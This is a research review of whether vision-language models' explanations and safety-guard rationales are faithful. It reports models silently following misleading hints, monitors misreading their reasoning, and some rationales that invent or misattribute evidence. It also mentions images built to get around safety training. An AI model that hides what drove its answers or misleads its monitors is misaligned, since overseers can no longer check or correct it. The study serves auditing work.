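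The main result has several limits. Adding the written hint changed both how strong the suggestion was and how easy it was to mention, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a hint causes errors. The researchers also chose to focus on this comparison after the fact, and the rise in errors is not statistically significant after correcting for all 24 comparisons of this type. A language model judged which explanations mentioned a hint, although it agreed with people's final labels in 112 of 113 sampled judgments.

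The pattern isn't universal. When the written hint was added to the polygon questions, three of four small open models made more errors but fewer silent ones. With recolored photographs, all four made more errors and more silent errors. Newer commercial models also follow hints, at least in small tests. The model listed as GPT-6 Luna chose the hinted answer in 19 of 22 picture-comparison questions and never mentioned a hint, but it followed none of the 48 hints about recolored photographs.

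### When the reader doesn't know about the hint

A checker outside an experiment usually doesn't know what might have misled the model. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. It used math problems in which the image contained the whole question, so the only relevant text was a misleading hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer. A second vision-language model, acting as a monitor, then judged the reasoning.

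The monitor could often find a hint in the reasoning of models trained to reason at length when the researchers prompted it to look for one. But when they asked only whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image, the monitor often misclassified these long, fluent arguments as real visual reasoning. Models without this training mentioned hints less often, but their shorter explanations more often contradicted the image, which the monitor could detect. A better reasoning model may therefore be harder to audit when the auditor doesn't already suspect a particular influence.

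### Rules that models state and then break

Researchers can also ask a model to state its general rule, then check whether the model follows it. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Call an Apple Red*, using line drawings that software had partly colored in. They asked five VLMs and 173 people to state what share of an object must be a given color for it to count as that color, and to name the colors of objects. If the stated threshold is X%, the rule requires "red" when at least X% of the drawing is red and "white" otherwise.

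GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a strong typical color. In one example, it set a threshold of 50% for the colored share, described an apple as "predominantly white", and answered "red". Poor perception doesn't seem to be the cause, because GPT-5-mini estimated the colored share quite accurately when asked directly. Four of the five models named a color for 15% to 25% of the familiar objects that contained no color, but none did this for abstract shapes.

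The paper concludes that people follow their rules, but the thresholds they stated were higher than the ones they used. People who gave a threshold before the task set it at 60% on average, then started using the color name at about 33%. Those who gave it afterwards chose 52% but had used about 26%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this gap to people overestimating how much of a picture is colored. In the earlier research they cite, such overestimates were 10% to 20%, which seems too small to explain the whole gap.

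People and models differed more clearly in how they treated different kinds of objects. People applied much the same standard to apples, blue strawberries and pentagons. At matched levels of color, the models broke their own rules 5 to 32 percentage points more often for familiar objects in their usual colors than for shapes. The models' stated thresholds also tended to rise with the amount of color in the drawing, from about 30% to over 60% for Qwen3.5-9B. That model seems to have made up its rule partly to suit the picture, which makes the rule a poor guide to how it will judge the next one.

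### Answers that don't need the image

An explanation that cites visual evidence can't be faithful if the model would have given the same answer to any image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. On six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Their reasoning looked the same as it did when they had real images.

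Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and was more than 10% more accurate than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations of X-rays without access to the images, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches a model what to do with them. It also argues that a model can do almost as well on the usual training objective while ignoring the image. Across the paper's ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models could answer 46% of the questions correctly without the image.

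A model that describes an image when none was provided might still use a real image when it gets one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't show whether the model used the image it was given. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray. A model that relies properly on the image should change a correct answer if the new patient's condition is the opposite, and keep it if the condition is the same.

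| Model | Correct answers changed, opposite condition | Correct answers changed, same condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. If it explained one of those answers by describing a shadow on the lung, a radiologist might confirm the shadow, but it would have had no effect on the answer. The top three models did use the image, but when the right answer was reversed, they still repeated their original answer on about half the questions they had first answered correctly. They were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked area than in those that didn't, so their confidence wouldn't help a doctor identify the answers that relied on it.

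Models can also rely on clinical notes instead of the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays were normal, and supplied clinical text with each one. GPT-5 was 83% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but was still 82% with the original text and the wrong patient's X-ray. Relying on the text was reasonable, since GPT-5 scored 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. But a doctor who wanted a second opinion on the X-ray would have received an answer based mostly on the notes.

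### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Many factors influence a model's computation, and a short text can't list them all. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still accurately report other factors that mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava tested chains of thought on questions without images. In the smaller models, the usual hint test classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those unfaithful chains with three dots. This changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the text had affected those answers.

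They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Let p(input, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

where the model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If removing the hint but keeping the new reasoning gives 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points. For a hint attributed to a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in every small model and task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

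*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) takes a similar view. It treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning, and argues that each hint test covers only one shortcut. This approach can identify cases where the reasoning does not affect the answer. Some evidence from VLMs also supports it. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut chains of thought short at different points and found that models trained to reason did better on math problems the more of their reasoning they kept. However, the 18 models they studied often settled on an answer within the first few steps and then mostly reinforced it.

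Reasoning can affect an answer without revealing where the answer came from. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and the argument then leads it to choose B. The hint has a large indirect effect on the answer through the argument, but the reader never learns about the hint.

Reasoning may also affect a model's final answer just by stating an answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 questions about recolored photographs with misleading hints, and had it continue from different texts. It got 3 right when it continued from its own misled reasoning, and 30 when it continued from reasoning it had written without the hints. It got 38 right when they supplied only the answer it had given without the hints, and 1 when they supplied the reasoning from that attempt with the answer removed. The edited reasoning was mostly generic, so more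 specific visual reasoning might have done better. Still, the result shows that replacing the reasoning can change an answer even if the argument itself has no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times. One model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions, which they take as a sign that the omissions are often due to limited space. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would be enough to produce this result, and someone who read a single explanation would then usually see no mention of it. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the smaller models.

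Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful, and they are right. But whether an explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete, an auditor who needs to know what decided the answer can't check an influence that the text doesn't mention.

### What a checker can do with an unfaithful explanation

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. The rugby explanation mentioned an oval ball. A person who finds an oval ball in the original photo can conclude that the sport is probably rugby, even if the model would have given the same answer without the ball. Similarly, a moderator can reject a rationale that cites a weapon that isn't in the picture, without knowing why the model blocked the image.

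In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues check whether the reasoning steps that describe an image match what it shows, separately from whether the final answer is right. A model can reach a right answer through false descriptions, or describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. Someone who can see the image can often detect either problem without knowing how the model works internally.

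Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to predict what the model will do next. A radiologist who confirms a shadow on one X-ray has good evidence about that patient. But a hundred such confirmations would badly mislead a hospital deciding whether to use LLaVA-Med, because the model would also have answered "yes" for a hundred healthy patients. Swapping in healthy patients' X-rays would reveal this without anyone reading an explanation.

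## Can rationales make image safety decisions checkable?

A multimodal safety guard is a model that decides whether content is harmful. It may screen what people upload, what they ask an AI system, or what the system answers. Older guards output only a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Many recent ones also write a rationale, which a reviewer can compare with the image and the policy.

Sometimes an image and text are harmful only in combination. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the message "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Together they suggest a risk of suicide. A reviewer couldn't tell from a bare "unsafe" label whether the guard had made this connection.

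Having a guard write its rationale before the verdict can improve the verdict. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a VLM's safety labels with those of experts on 150 examples. When the VLM wrote a structured analysis before each label, experts agreed with 88% of its "harmful" labels, compared with 61% when it gave labels alone. However, it also missed 22% of the harmful examples, up from 16%.

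The other reason for rationales is to let people check a model's decisions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that human moderators can't verify the decisions of models that output only a score, which makes those models hard to trust and debug.

### Writing reasons for a known label

GuardReasoner-Omni moderates text, images, video and audio. Its 181,000 training examples come from existing safety datasets, and larger models wrote the reasoning for them:

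1. A teacher model receives the content and the correct label, and writes steps that lead to that label. The prompt tells it to stay faithful to the content, cover as many harmful elements as it can find, and not mention that it was given the label.
2. A judge model, which also has the label, checks whether the reasoning is consistent, complete and faithful to the content.
3. The teacher fixes the problems that the judge found. If the output still fails the format and label checks after three attempts at the whole process, the researchers discard the example.

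The guard then learns to write its reasoning before its verdict, although the teacher had the verdict from the start. Many of the machine-written datasets described earlier have the same reversal. The judge may catch an invented detail, but the automatic checks cover only the format and the label.

Next comes reinforcement learning on examples that the guard gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. The reward is

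reward = F × (A − C)

where F is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. A is 0.5 for a correct verdict on the user's request plus 0.5 for a correct verdict on the AI's response. C is a penalty for length, which applies only if both verdicts are correct and the output has more than 250 tokens. For an output of L tokens, it is

C = 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250).

This reward doesn't depend on whether the rationale is true. A 200-token output with two correct verdicts and a false rationale gets 1.0, while a 500-token output with the same verdicts and an accurate rationale gets about 0.7. In the larger version of the guard, this stage cut the average output from 280 tokens to 177, and the verdicts became slightly more accurate. Shorter rationales take less time to read, but Zhu and colleagues don't report whether they lost details that a reviewer would need.

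OmniGuard also covers all four types of content and has more than 210,000 training examples. Its teacher models receive the correct label and the violated policy categories, then write a critique that explains them. OmniGuard itself outputs its verdict first, then the categories, then the critique, so the critique is a post-hoc explanation, even though Zhu and colleagues describe it as an "intermediate representation of the model's decision process".

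Learning to write critiques may still improve a guard's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues trained the same base model with and without critiques and compared F1, a score out of 100 that rises when a guard catches more harmful content and flags less harmless content. Training with critiques raised F1 from 74.0 to 75.2 for images and by 1.5 to 2.1 points for text, video and audio. Another table in the paper gives the image score with critiques as 74.9, which would reduce the gain from 1.2 points to 0.9.

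GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard both claim that their guards are easier to interpret. GuardReasoner-Omni supports this with F1 on 32 benchmarks and a few worked examples, and OmniGuard with accuracy and F1 on 15 benchmarks. These scores measure only the verdicts, so a guard could achieve them with rationales full of errors.

OmniGuard's prompt includes written safety guidelines, and its output lists the violated categories. GuardReasoner-Omni is prompted only to judge whether the content is harmful, so its rationale may not correspond to any rule that a safety reviewer has to apply.

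### Looking for harm in the reasoning

GuardTrace-VL checks a model's reasoning as well as its answer, because the reasoning can be harmful even when the answer isn't. In one example, a VLM's reasoning explains how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, but its final answer recommends calling a professional. A guard that checks only the question and answer could approve this exchange. GuardTrace-VL takes in the image, question, reasoning and answer, writes an analysis, then rates the whole exchange as safe, potentially harmful or harmful.

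To build its training data, Xiang and colleagues took harmful text requests and added images. Some images matched the request, some were irrelevant, and some were designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by showing the request as text in the picture. VLMs then reasoned about these inputs and answered them, and three other VLMs rated the results. How far the raters agreed determined how the researchers used each example:

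- For 4,625 examples, all three agreed, and the guard learned to reproduce their judgment.
- For 4,950, two agreed, and the guard learned to prefer the majority's analysis to the minority's.
- For 287, all three disagreed, and human experts chose the right analysis.

The last round of training used the expert-labeled examples and 726 others that the guard had misjudged. Three experts reviewed all 2,000 test examples. GuardTrace-VL had an F1 of 93.1 on this test set, compared with 88.9 for GPT-5 and 79.6 for the best existing multimodal guard.

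This shows that a small model can find dangerous content in another model's reasoning. But the experts' labels don't cover whether the reasoning is true. If a VLM describes a lock that isn't in the picture and then declines to help, the exchange counts as safe. GuardTrace-VL also writes its own rationale before rating an exchange, but its test scores measure only the rating.

### Rationales with false details

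In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the rationales themselves. They tested eight methods on four datasets of harmful and harmless memes about COVID-19 (Harm-C), US politics (Harm-P), women (MAMI) and LGBTQ+ Pride (PrideMM). Three methods add steps such as retrieving similar memes or having two models debate. The other five let the model inspect the image more closely, for example by zooming in. The baseline was a simple prompt to describe the meme, explain step by step why it is or isn't harmful, and then give a verdict. They used five VLMs, all from the Qwen family, but did not run every method on all five.

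The visual evidence score applies FaithScore's claim-by-claim method to safety rationales. A VLM judges whether the image supports each visual claim in a rationale. The score is the percentage of the rationale's visual claims judged to be supported, averaged over the dataset.

One Harm-C meme shows a man holding a bottle of bleach, with captions that call it medicine and say "I hear it kills the virus". A model trained with Thyme, a method that teaches models to crop and enlarge images while reasoning, mistook the bleach for cough drops and called the meme a benign political joke. Like FaithScore, the visual evidence score gives this decisive mistake no more weight than a trivial one.

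More accurate verdicts didn't reliably come with better evidence. On Harm-C with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Thyme raised accuracy from the baseline's 66.4% to 78.9%, but the visual evidence score fell from 73.3 to 71.4 out of 100. This drop is small and could be noise. Even with Thyme's higher accuracy, though, more than a quarter of the visual claims in its rationales failed the check on average.

Larger models didn't consistently do better, and neither did methods that let the model zoom in. One of these methods, DyFo, used a visual tool on only 21% to 28% of memes in three of the datasets with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its crops often kept nearly the whole image. Claims about attributes and relationships failed more often than claims about what was present. This is a problem for moderation because whether a meme is an attack can depend on who is doing what to whom.

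The score probably overstates the number of falsehoods, because some true claims can't be confirmed from the image. For a still from the TV comedy *Red Dwarf*, Wang and colleagues count "played by Chris Barrie" as an error because the picture contains no actor's name, but Barrie did play that character. They report no human check of the scores. In another example, the image was too blurry for them to read the captions, so they accepted the VLM's output, which said the rationale had misquoted the captions.

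### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A rationale can describe a meme accurately and still be wrong about why it is harmful. Wang and colleagues define three such errors:

- **Over-flagging:** the meme is harmless, but the guard calls it harmful and the rationale gives an unsupported harmful interpretation.
- **Under-flagging:** the meme is harmful, but the guard calls it harmless and the rationale identifies no harm.
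- **Mis-attribution:** the guard correctly calls the meme harmful, but the rationale gives the wrong target, type of harm or stance.

They combine the rates of these errors, O, U and M, into a safety attribution score:

safety attribution score = 1 − (O + U + M) / 3

Over-flagging and under-flagging both require a wrong verdict, so a reviewer who knew the right verdict would already know something had gone wrong. Only mis-attribution involves a right verdict given for a wrong reason. The table shows the percentage of correctly flagged harmful memes that were mis-attributed with the baseline prompt. Wang and colleagues included only rationales with no visual errors, so misreading the image shouldn't be the cause.

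| Model | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-VL | 14.3% | 27.1% | 16.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | 21.6% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.5% | 35.6% | 18.3% | 40.9% |

The combined score makes it hard to see how often a model gives a correct verdict with the wrong reason. Qwen3-8B-VL scored 77.2 out of 100 on PrideMM, although nearly half of its correct "harmful" verdicts came with the wrong reason.

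Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the dataset's labels. Harm-C and Harm-P label each target as an individual, an organization, a community or society. A meme that mocks a politician and their party could fit more than one of these.

The other two error rates, over-flagging and under-flagging, are low partly because the test for them is lenient. A language model checks the rationale without the image and treats every visual detail in it as true. It counts over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation. It counts under-flagging only if the rationale mentions clearly harmful content and then explains it away, so a guard that misses a slur doesn't count. Qwen3-32B-VL gave the wrong verdict on 35% of Harm-C memes, but its over-flagging and under-flagging rates were only 2.7% and 1.2%.

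### Rewarding better-supported rationales

Wang and colleagues also propose a training method, TCG-RL, that rewards a model for using visual tools only when they improve the rationale. It works as follows:

1. The original model writes a rationale for each training meme without tools. Its visual evidence score becomes the reference for that meme.
2. During training, the model writes eight responses to each meme and can crop, resize or rotate the image.
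3. A response gets a bonus if its visual evidence score beats the reference by more than a set margin, and a penalty if it falls short by more than that margin. Further rewards cover the format, the verdict and the quality of the evidence.

The results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B look impressive:

| Dataset | Accuracy, Thyme | Accuracy, TCG-RL | Visual evidence, Thyme | Visual evidence, TCG-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
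| Harm-C | 78.9% | 78.0% | 71.4 | 94.5 |
| Harm-P | 65.1% | 65.3% | 76.2 | 97.0 |
| MAMI | 78.3% | 77.3% | 80.7 | 97.8 |
| PrideMM | 74.6% | 76.8% | 77.5 | 95.8 |

The safety attribution score also rose, by 3 to 15 points. Without the bonus and penalty in step 3, the visual evidence score on Harm-C was only 81.9, so comparing each response with a reference seems to help.

However, the visual evidence score is both the training reward and the test. A model can raise it by describing images more accurately or by making fewer or vaguer claims. The bleach meme suggests some of the gain comes from vagueness. The model trained with TCG-RL correctly called the meme harmful, but its rationale mentions only "a political figure and a product". Nothing in that description is false, but a moderator who read it wouldn't learn that the product was bleach.

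Another Harm-C meme has the caption "Can't die of COVID if you kill yourself!!" The TCG-RL rationale for this meme received a perfect visual evidence score. It quotes the caption but describes the harm as mocking a serious health issue and spreading misinformation, without addressing the reference to suicide. To find out whether TCG-RL makes decisions easier to check, researchers would need people to judge whether its rationales include the decisive details.

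### What moderators and appellants could do with a rationale

A moderator who has the image can check whether it contains the details in the rationale and whether the named rule covers them. A false detail is a good reason to review the verdict but not to overturn it automatically, because many right verdicts come with wrong reasons, as with the refusals that Zhang and Liu studied. Mis-attribution can still do harm when the verdict stands, for example if the platform penalizes insulting a politician differently from attacking a minority.

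Someone appealing against a removal often knows more about the image than the moderator, and could point out that the rationale names the wrong person or misses a joke. But if the rationale doesn't reflect what led to the verdict, disproving it may not change the verdict, and the guard could flag the same image again with a new reason. Appeals also mostly reveal harmless images that the guard blocked, because people whose harmful images get through have no reason to complain.

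*ExPO-HM* (2025), which presents a system that explains hateful memes before classifying them, describes its explanations as a way to reduce the burden on human moderators. No study seems to have measured this for rationales from a multimodal guard. The closest evidence comes from Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, who had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judge text posts. Each moderator judged 800 posts in each of three conditions:

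- **No explanation.** Moderators saw only the post.
- **Generic explanation.** They also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke.
- **Structured explanation.** They saw the post with labels on the relevant words, such as which ones named the target and which made a dehumanizing comparison.

Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Generic explanations saved no time. With structured explanations, 36% of moderators were significantly faster and 12% were significantly slower.

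Neither type of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the 10% of posts that broke the policy but came with a wrong explanation. This is encouraging because, in an earlier experiment cited by Calabrese and colleagues, wrong explanations could persuade crowd workers to change their minds. Professionals who know the policy well may be harder to mislead, but the explanations didn't help them catch more mistakes either.

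The explanations in this study were also better than a guard model would produce. Most came from human annotations, because the best available model for writing structured explanations had an F1 of only about 53. A rationale about a meme would take longer to check than a few labeled words, since the moderator has to compare it with the picture.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 is the law most directly relevant to image moderation. When a platform removes or restricts a user's content, it generally has to give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied, and any use of automated tools. Most platforms must also let users complain, and can't use only automated tools to decide those complaints.

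A guard's rationale could serve as a first draft of this statement, but the platform remains responsible for what the statement says. A false visual detail in the rationale would introduce a factual error, and a mis-attribution could lead the platform to cite the wrong rule. The platform would also have to add information that the rationale can't supply, such as how to appeal.

The EU AI Act of 2024 has stricter duties, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI in some medical devices. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list. Three articles bear on explanations:

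- **Article 13** requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- **Article 14** requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override its output.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right doesn't extend to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

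Under the Act as adopted, the duties start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The outcome of that proposal determines whether an organization must already comply.

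A generated explanation probably wouldn't be enough to meet any of these duties. Under Article 86, the organization has to explain how it used the AI's output, and the model may have no information about whether a person reviewed the case or what else that person considered. An unfaithful explanation could also be wrong about the main elements of the decision. Tests that edit the cited evidence, like those of Ding and colleagues, could help show whether a stated reason affects the output.

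Article 14 concerns what the human overseer is able to do, and a persuasive rationale can make that person less likely to override the system. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when they had only a text explanation. An organization could test its oversight by adding wrong verdicts that have convincing rationales to reviewers' normal work and counting how many they overturn.

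## Which forms of explanation make checking easier?

Suppose a VLM is given a photo of a road and answers that the speed limit is 40. If it explains that a sign shows 40, anyone with the photo can check the sign at a glance. If it explains that the scene suggests a school zone, the checker has to look for crossings and school buildings, decide whether they add up to a school zone, and know what limit applies there, which is most of the work of answering the question.

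Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compare the ideal case to a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. To support this, they list 29 experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In five, the explanations made answers verifiable, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, most explanations described what had influenced the AI. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence.

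The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations made answers verifiable, and they already knew the experiments' results. Few of the five successful experiments involved images, as one used mazes and the other four used questions in words. Three experiments on image classification used heat maps or example images, which Fok and Weld judged not to make answers verifiable.

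Checking can also show that an explanation is false without showing that the answer is wrong. If the sign reads 60, the explanation is false, but the limit might still be 40 because of another sign. Some questions also need several pieces of evidence. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the maze exit with the shortest route and highlights only that route. The highlight lets a person confirm that the route reaches the exit, but not that the other routes are longer. Similarly, if a VLM explained which of three cars was closest by describing only that car, the explanation wouldn't let a person confirm that the other two were farther away.

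### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people verify an answer when doing so takes little effort, and their maze experiments show how much the form of an explanation affects that effort. Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the picture of the maze, while others read the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". In medium and large mazes, participants who read the list accepted wrong answers more often than those who saw the highlighting. The list readers did no better than people who received no explanation, presumably because they had to trace each direction on the picture.

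In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results come from an image task in which the AI's errors were unusually easy to expose, because a wrong path always went through a wall and the explanation showed where. A VLM's explanation for a wrong answer about a photo can cite only details that are in the photo, so checking those details may not expose the error. The result about written directions probably does apply to photos, since a reader who is told about "the small sign behind the second van" still has to find it.

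### Arguments for and against the answer

Reasons to doubt an answer might help people who cannot check it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using text-only explanations of hard math, physics and chemistry problems. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong.

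One group saw only the answer. Another saw the model's full chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it. The last two groups read post-hoc explanations. One argued only for the answer, and the other, called a dual explanation, argued both for and against it. For the road photo, a dual explanation might cite the 40 on the sign, then add that glare covers part of the first digit, which could be a 9.

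| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as dual explanations did. The traces raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Summaries slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether they are right or wrong, and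 that only dual explanations help people tell the two apart.

Dual explanations stand out for reducing how often people accepted wrong answers, by about seven points. An auditor would care most about this result, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. They called 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the reasoning traces, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). With dual explanations, however, they judged more answers correctly when they found the explanation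 helpful (64% versus 51%).

Dual explanations may help less when someone can see the evidence. Participants who said they already knew the solution to a problem judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 62% with a dual explanation, though these subgroups were small. A sighted person looking at a clear road sign is in a similar position. Among participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 47% with only the answer and 64% with a dual explanation. A doctor who is unsure about a shadow on an X-ray may be more like this second group. A VLM could also invent visual details for both sides of the argument, which a text-only experiment can't test.

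*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested whether heat maps help people predict if a model will correctly answer a question about an image. Maps of where the model attended didn't improve predictions, and people tended to expect a right answer whenever the map marked a relevant area. The researchers then added a second map that marked areas likely to cause an error. They report that the two maps together were more helpful, especially when the model had attended to the right area but still answered wrongly.

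### The same kind of help on two tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that the best kind of AI support depends on the task. Its studies used visual puzzles and logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The LSAT study used only text. Eighty students each answered ten questions, with advice that was right on six and wrong on four. Below, "recovery" means that a student rejected wrong advice and chose the right answer.

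| Support on LSAT questions | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, so students weren't just agreeing with the AI more often. Students were also more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. This is better evidence for written explanations than most of the results with images, though students still failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice.

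The visual puzzles, called RAVEN matrices, show a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks the panel that completes the pattern. The 100 students were again split into groups of 20. Those who worked alone were 24.6% accurate, while the four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between them. Students who read the model's explanation agreed with 84.2% of right advice and recovered from 16.2% of wrong advice. Those who saw the model's probability for each option agreed with right advice less often (75.8%) and recovered from wrong advice more often (37.5%), but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

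In a separate experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation or heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last step.

The researchers suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because both are arguments in language. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, a student must translate the words back into shapes and positions, much as participants did with written directions through the mazes. LSAT questions also contain the facts needed to check the argument, whereas the science problems Palod and colleagues used require outside knowledge.

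But ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles. Claude had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes gave it the counts. A current VLM might explain the puzzles much better, so the gap may partly reflect the quality of the explanations.

### Plain steps, plans and subproblems

Developers can also arrange the same reasoning in different ways. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six arrangements with 50 participants, using text-only questions about arithmetic, facts and logic. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning. The researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly in every format, then planted one error in some explanations. Participants had to find the faulty step or report that there was none.

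| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

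Plain steps did best on both measures of checking, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did much worse. Participants most often said the series of subproblems made errors easiest to locate. That format worked well for locating errors, but it also produced the most false alarms.

The differences in false alarms are uncertain. Each format received about 50 judgments, including those with planted errors, so 7.7% and 20.8% may be only about three false alarms apart. The differences in locating errors are larger, but a planted arithmetic error may be easier to find than a mistake a model makes naturally, and finding it isn't the same as judging the final answer. With images, a step can follow logically from the one before and still describe something that isn't there, so a checker would need to compare each step with the image as well as with the other steps.

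### Linking claims to their evidence

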